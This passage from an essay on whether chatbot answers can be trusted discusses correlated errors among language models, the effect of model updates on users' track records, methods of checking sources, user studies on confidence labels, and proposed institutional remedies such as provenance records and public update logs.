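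Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two students who had never met would agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. The 60 percent also can't be used as *r* in the formula, because it is a rate of agreement.

Later studies estimated *r* itself. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The questions included many on which people disagree, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' errors may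 be defensible minority opinions.

The correlation may be higher among the best models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Judging other models' responses is different from answering a question about medicines, and neither study shows what *r* would be for drug combinations.

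Asking the same chatbot repeatedly isn't much better than asking it once. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy.

Some high correlations are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar architecture and similar training on human feedback as possible causes. But forecasters can make the same errors without sharing a flaw. If an election has a surprising result, everyone who sensibly gave it a low probability will be wrong in the same direction.

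*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the broader point that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of the questions correctly, and on the hard half each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the other. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25 across all the questions, only because both find the same questions hard. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the correlation in the newer studies, though. Kohli attributes to difficulty less than a seventh of the shortfall in the nine models' accuracy on the main set of questions. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models hardly changed the correlation between leading models on their main test.

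Why two chatbots make the same mistakes matters less to the woman than to researchers. If she can't tell whether her question is hard, the chatbots' agreement is weaker evidence both when they share training data and when they just tend to get the same hard questions wrong. But two pharmacists may also get the same hard questions wrong, and they may have learned from the same textbook. To show that chatbots give worse second opinions than people, researchers have to measure both in the same way. Kohli did so for the sentence task and found that the human answers were worth 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 for the models' answers.

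A source can make different mistakes without being more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were worth only 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8. Yet the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. The best second opinion comes from a source that is both accurate and different, such as a pharmacist or a database that pharmacists maintain.

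Durán's account counts acceptance and replication by others as signs of reliability. These results also weaken that kind of evidence, because four more models giving the same answer as the first may add very little confirmation.

### Why a track record is hard to keep

Someone who reads a newspaper for years can learn how far to trust it, partly because everyone sees the same articles and other readers point out mistakes. Wikipedia's enormous audience also shares the same pages and can look up earlier versions. But usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and someone who words the question differently may get a different one.

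The woman could keep her own record. To be fairly confident that a chatbot is wrong about medicines less than 1 percent of the time, she would need to see it answer about 300 questions in a row correctly. Even a chatbot that was wrong exactly 1 percent of the time would get 300 in a row right about one time in 20. At one question a week, her test would take almost six years, and she would need some other way to check every answer.

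By then the provider would probably have replaced the model several times. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because engineers can retrain or adjust them between conversations. If a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly ridiculed, it may have improved generally, or the company may have fixed only that answer.

This is the problem of update opacity again. Ferrario and Hatherley give several reasons why users may be unable to adjust to an update. The information they need may not exist because nobody recorded it, or it may be in documents they can't see. It may also be available but too technical or too long to use, as when a doctor in an emergency has no time to read it. They mainly discuss high-risk systems such as medical AI, but their analysis seems to fit chatbots even better, because chatbot users include people with no technical training.

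An update can mislead experienced users even if it is an improvement. Suppose a chatbot gets 960 of 1,000 questions right, and a new version corrects 30 of the 40 errors but makes ten new ones. Its accuracy rises from 96 to 98 percent, but someone who knows from experience that the chatbot used to get one of those ten questions right is now worse off. Ferrario and Hatherley mention *update compatibility*, Hatherley's term for limiting updates so that a system's behaviour stays the same where continuity matters.

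For reliabilists, updates raise the question of whether the propensity to be right belongs to the model or the product. If it belongs to the model, an update can remove it overnight without changing the product's name. If it belongs to the product, it depends on how the provider chooses and tests new versions, so the reliabilist has to assess the provider as well. On Simion and Kelp's functional account, it is easier to say what stays the same, because a chatbot can keep the function of informing people through many versions. But their account also requires a strong disposition to fulfil that function, which any new version might lack.

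### Checking a source without a record

People often judge sources whose track records they don't know. Magnus considers five ways of doing so and argues that none works well for chatbots. His examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, so some of his claims about what chatbots do are out of date.

People can rely on a source's *authority*. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have any, because it has a model of how people talk but not of the world they talk about. He accepts that a model trained only on records of the board game Othello seems to represent the board internally, but replies that a chatbot would mix what it learned about the game with what it learned about Shakespeare's play. Even if he is right, authority doesn't require an inner picture of the world. A printed table of drug doses has authority because of who compiled and checked it. A chatbot's authority could similarly come from good independent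 tests, if they covered the current version.

Magnus's argument about *style* is stronger. People who write like physicists tend to know some physics, because most people pick up the language while learning the subject. A language model learns the language whether or not it gets the physics right, so its fluency is a poor guide to its accuracy.

The *plausibility of the content* helps only to rule claims out. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone could tell from the name alone that this was wrong. But a mistake about two medicines can sound as plausible as the truth. People who offer a plausible guess usually say that they are guessing, and Magnus thinks chatbots don't. Current models sometimes do, although their stated confidence is imperfect.

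Another method is to *test the source on what you already know*. Magnus explains that this works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. He found that ChatGPT could give a good account of a well-known philosophical argument but a terrible one of a closely related, obscure thesis. Research by Kalai and colleagues suggests this may happen because models tend to be right about facts that appear often in their training text. Users are also most likely to know those facts. If the woman tests a chatbot on aspirin and ibuprofen, she will learn how it does on common questions, but her own question may be rare.

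Finally, people can *compare several sources*. Magnus thought that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, would be little better than asking once, and later studies of correlated errors largely support him. He also asked why anyone who will consult traditional sources anyway should bother with a chatbot. One answer is that checking a claim is often quicker than finding it. A chatbot might tell the woman that one of her medicines can affect how her kidneys clear the other, and she could then look for that warning in the leaflet.

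### What people do with the answers

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95 percent said they checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Comparing several chatbots was among the least common, though it may help little if chatbots share their errors. In the month before the survey, 81 percent had noticed at least one inaccurate answer, but the survey couldn't measure how many errors they missed.

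Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. By design, half the answers were wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose five times the right one. Some people also saw a label, percentage or sentence indicating high or low confidence, and some saw icons for sources.

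On average, people rated the accuracy of the chatbot's right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and its wrong answers at 3.63. The difference was similar between answers shown with high confidence (3.77) and low confidence (3.62), so people tended to think the chatbot was more accurate than not even when it showed low confidence. The type of indicator made little difference to how much people trusted the chatbot, and the researchers detected no difference once they revealed whether the answer was right.

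The participants weren't going to take labetalol because of a screenshot, and people may check more carefully when their own health is at stake. Still, the results suggest that calibration may not be enough, because a chatbot's accurate statements of confidence protect people only if they respond to them.

People also disagree about what stated confidence means. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some users took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked. This makes it harder for a chatbot to have what Jones calls rich trustworthiness, which requires signalling accurately what people can count on. A pharmacist who sees that a customer has misunderstood can explain again, but a chatbot gives everyone the same label, including people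 who will take "85 percent" to mean "verified".

### Remedies

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose changes to both AI systems and the institutions around them. The researchers work at Google, which sells AI systems. They focus mainly on future agents that will gather and spread knowledge with little human input, but many of their proposals apply to current chatbots.

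Marchal and colleagues want systems to show that they are competent in a field before anyone deploys them widely there, and to keep their knowledge up to date. They also want systems to be *falsifiable*, which means giving reasons that others can test and saying when a conclusion would no longer hold. A chatbot might tell the woman that her two medicines are safe together unless she has kidney disease. That would help her even if she never read the rest of its reasoning. Longer explanations are riskier. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not be how it reached its answer, and that the mere presence of an explanation can make people overconfident.

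The proposals most relevant to shared errors concern where information comes from. Marchal and colleagues worry that AI systems will publish mistakes that other systems then repeat, so that one source looks like many. With signed records of who or what produced a text, readers could see that three websites had copied the same model. The researchers admit that these records wouldn't show that the text was true. The records would also work poorly if major companies refused to use them, and they could make it easier to track what people write.

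"Knowledge sanctuaries" are collections of basic knowledge that people have checked and that libraries, universities and other institutions protect. They would give users and developers a source whose mistakes differed from the models' own. But if every chatbot relied on the same collection, any error in it would reach all their users. The chatbots would probably be more accurate, but their remaining errors might be even more strongly correlated. It would therefore be wise to keep several collections under separate management.

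Public logs of important updates and retracted answers would help most with the missing track record. If a provider discovered that its chatbot had been wrong about two medicines since March, a log would let doctors and journalists find out. At present, the answer might change without any notice. Few patients would read the log, but a provider that keeps conversations could also contact the people who received the wrong answer, which a newspaper can rarely do. To find them, the provider would have to search through private conversations about people's health.

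Marchal and colleagues write that trustworthiness is partly "conferred" by the surrounding institutions. But a checked collection only helps make a system accurate, and a log only provides evidence that it is.

They also want the public to help decide how much error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine, and want people to be able to get mistakes corrected. A court or regulator couldn't question a provider about each of 12 million wrong answers a week, so it would have to examine samples and error rates, as an auditor does. That can still be accountability in Bovens's sense, but, like vouching for an overall success rate, it doesn't mean that anyone has vouched for what the woman was told about her two medicines.
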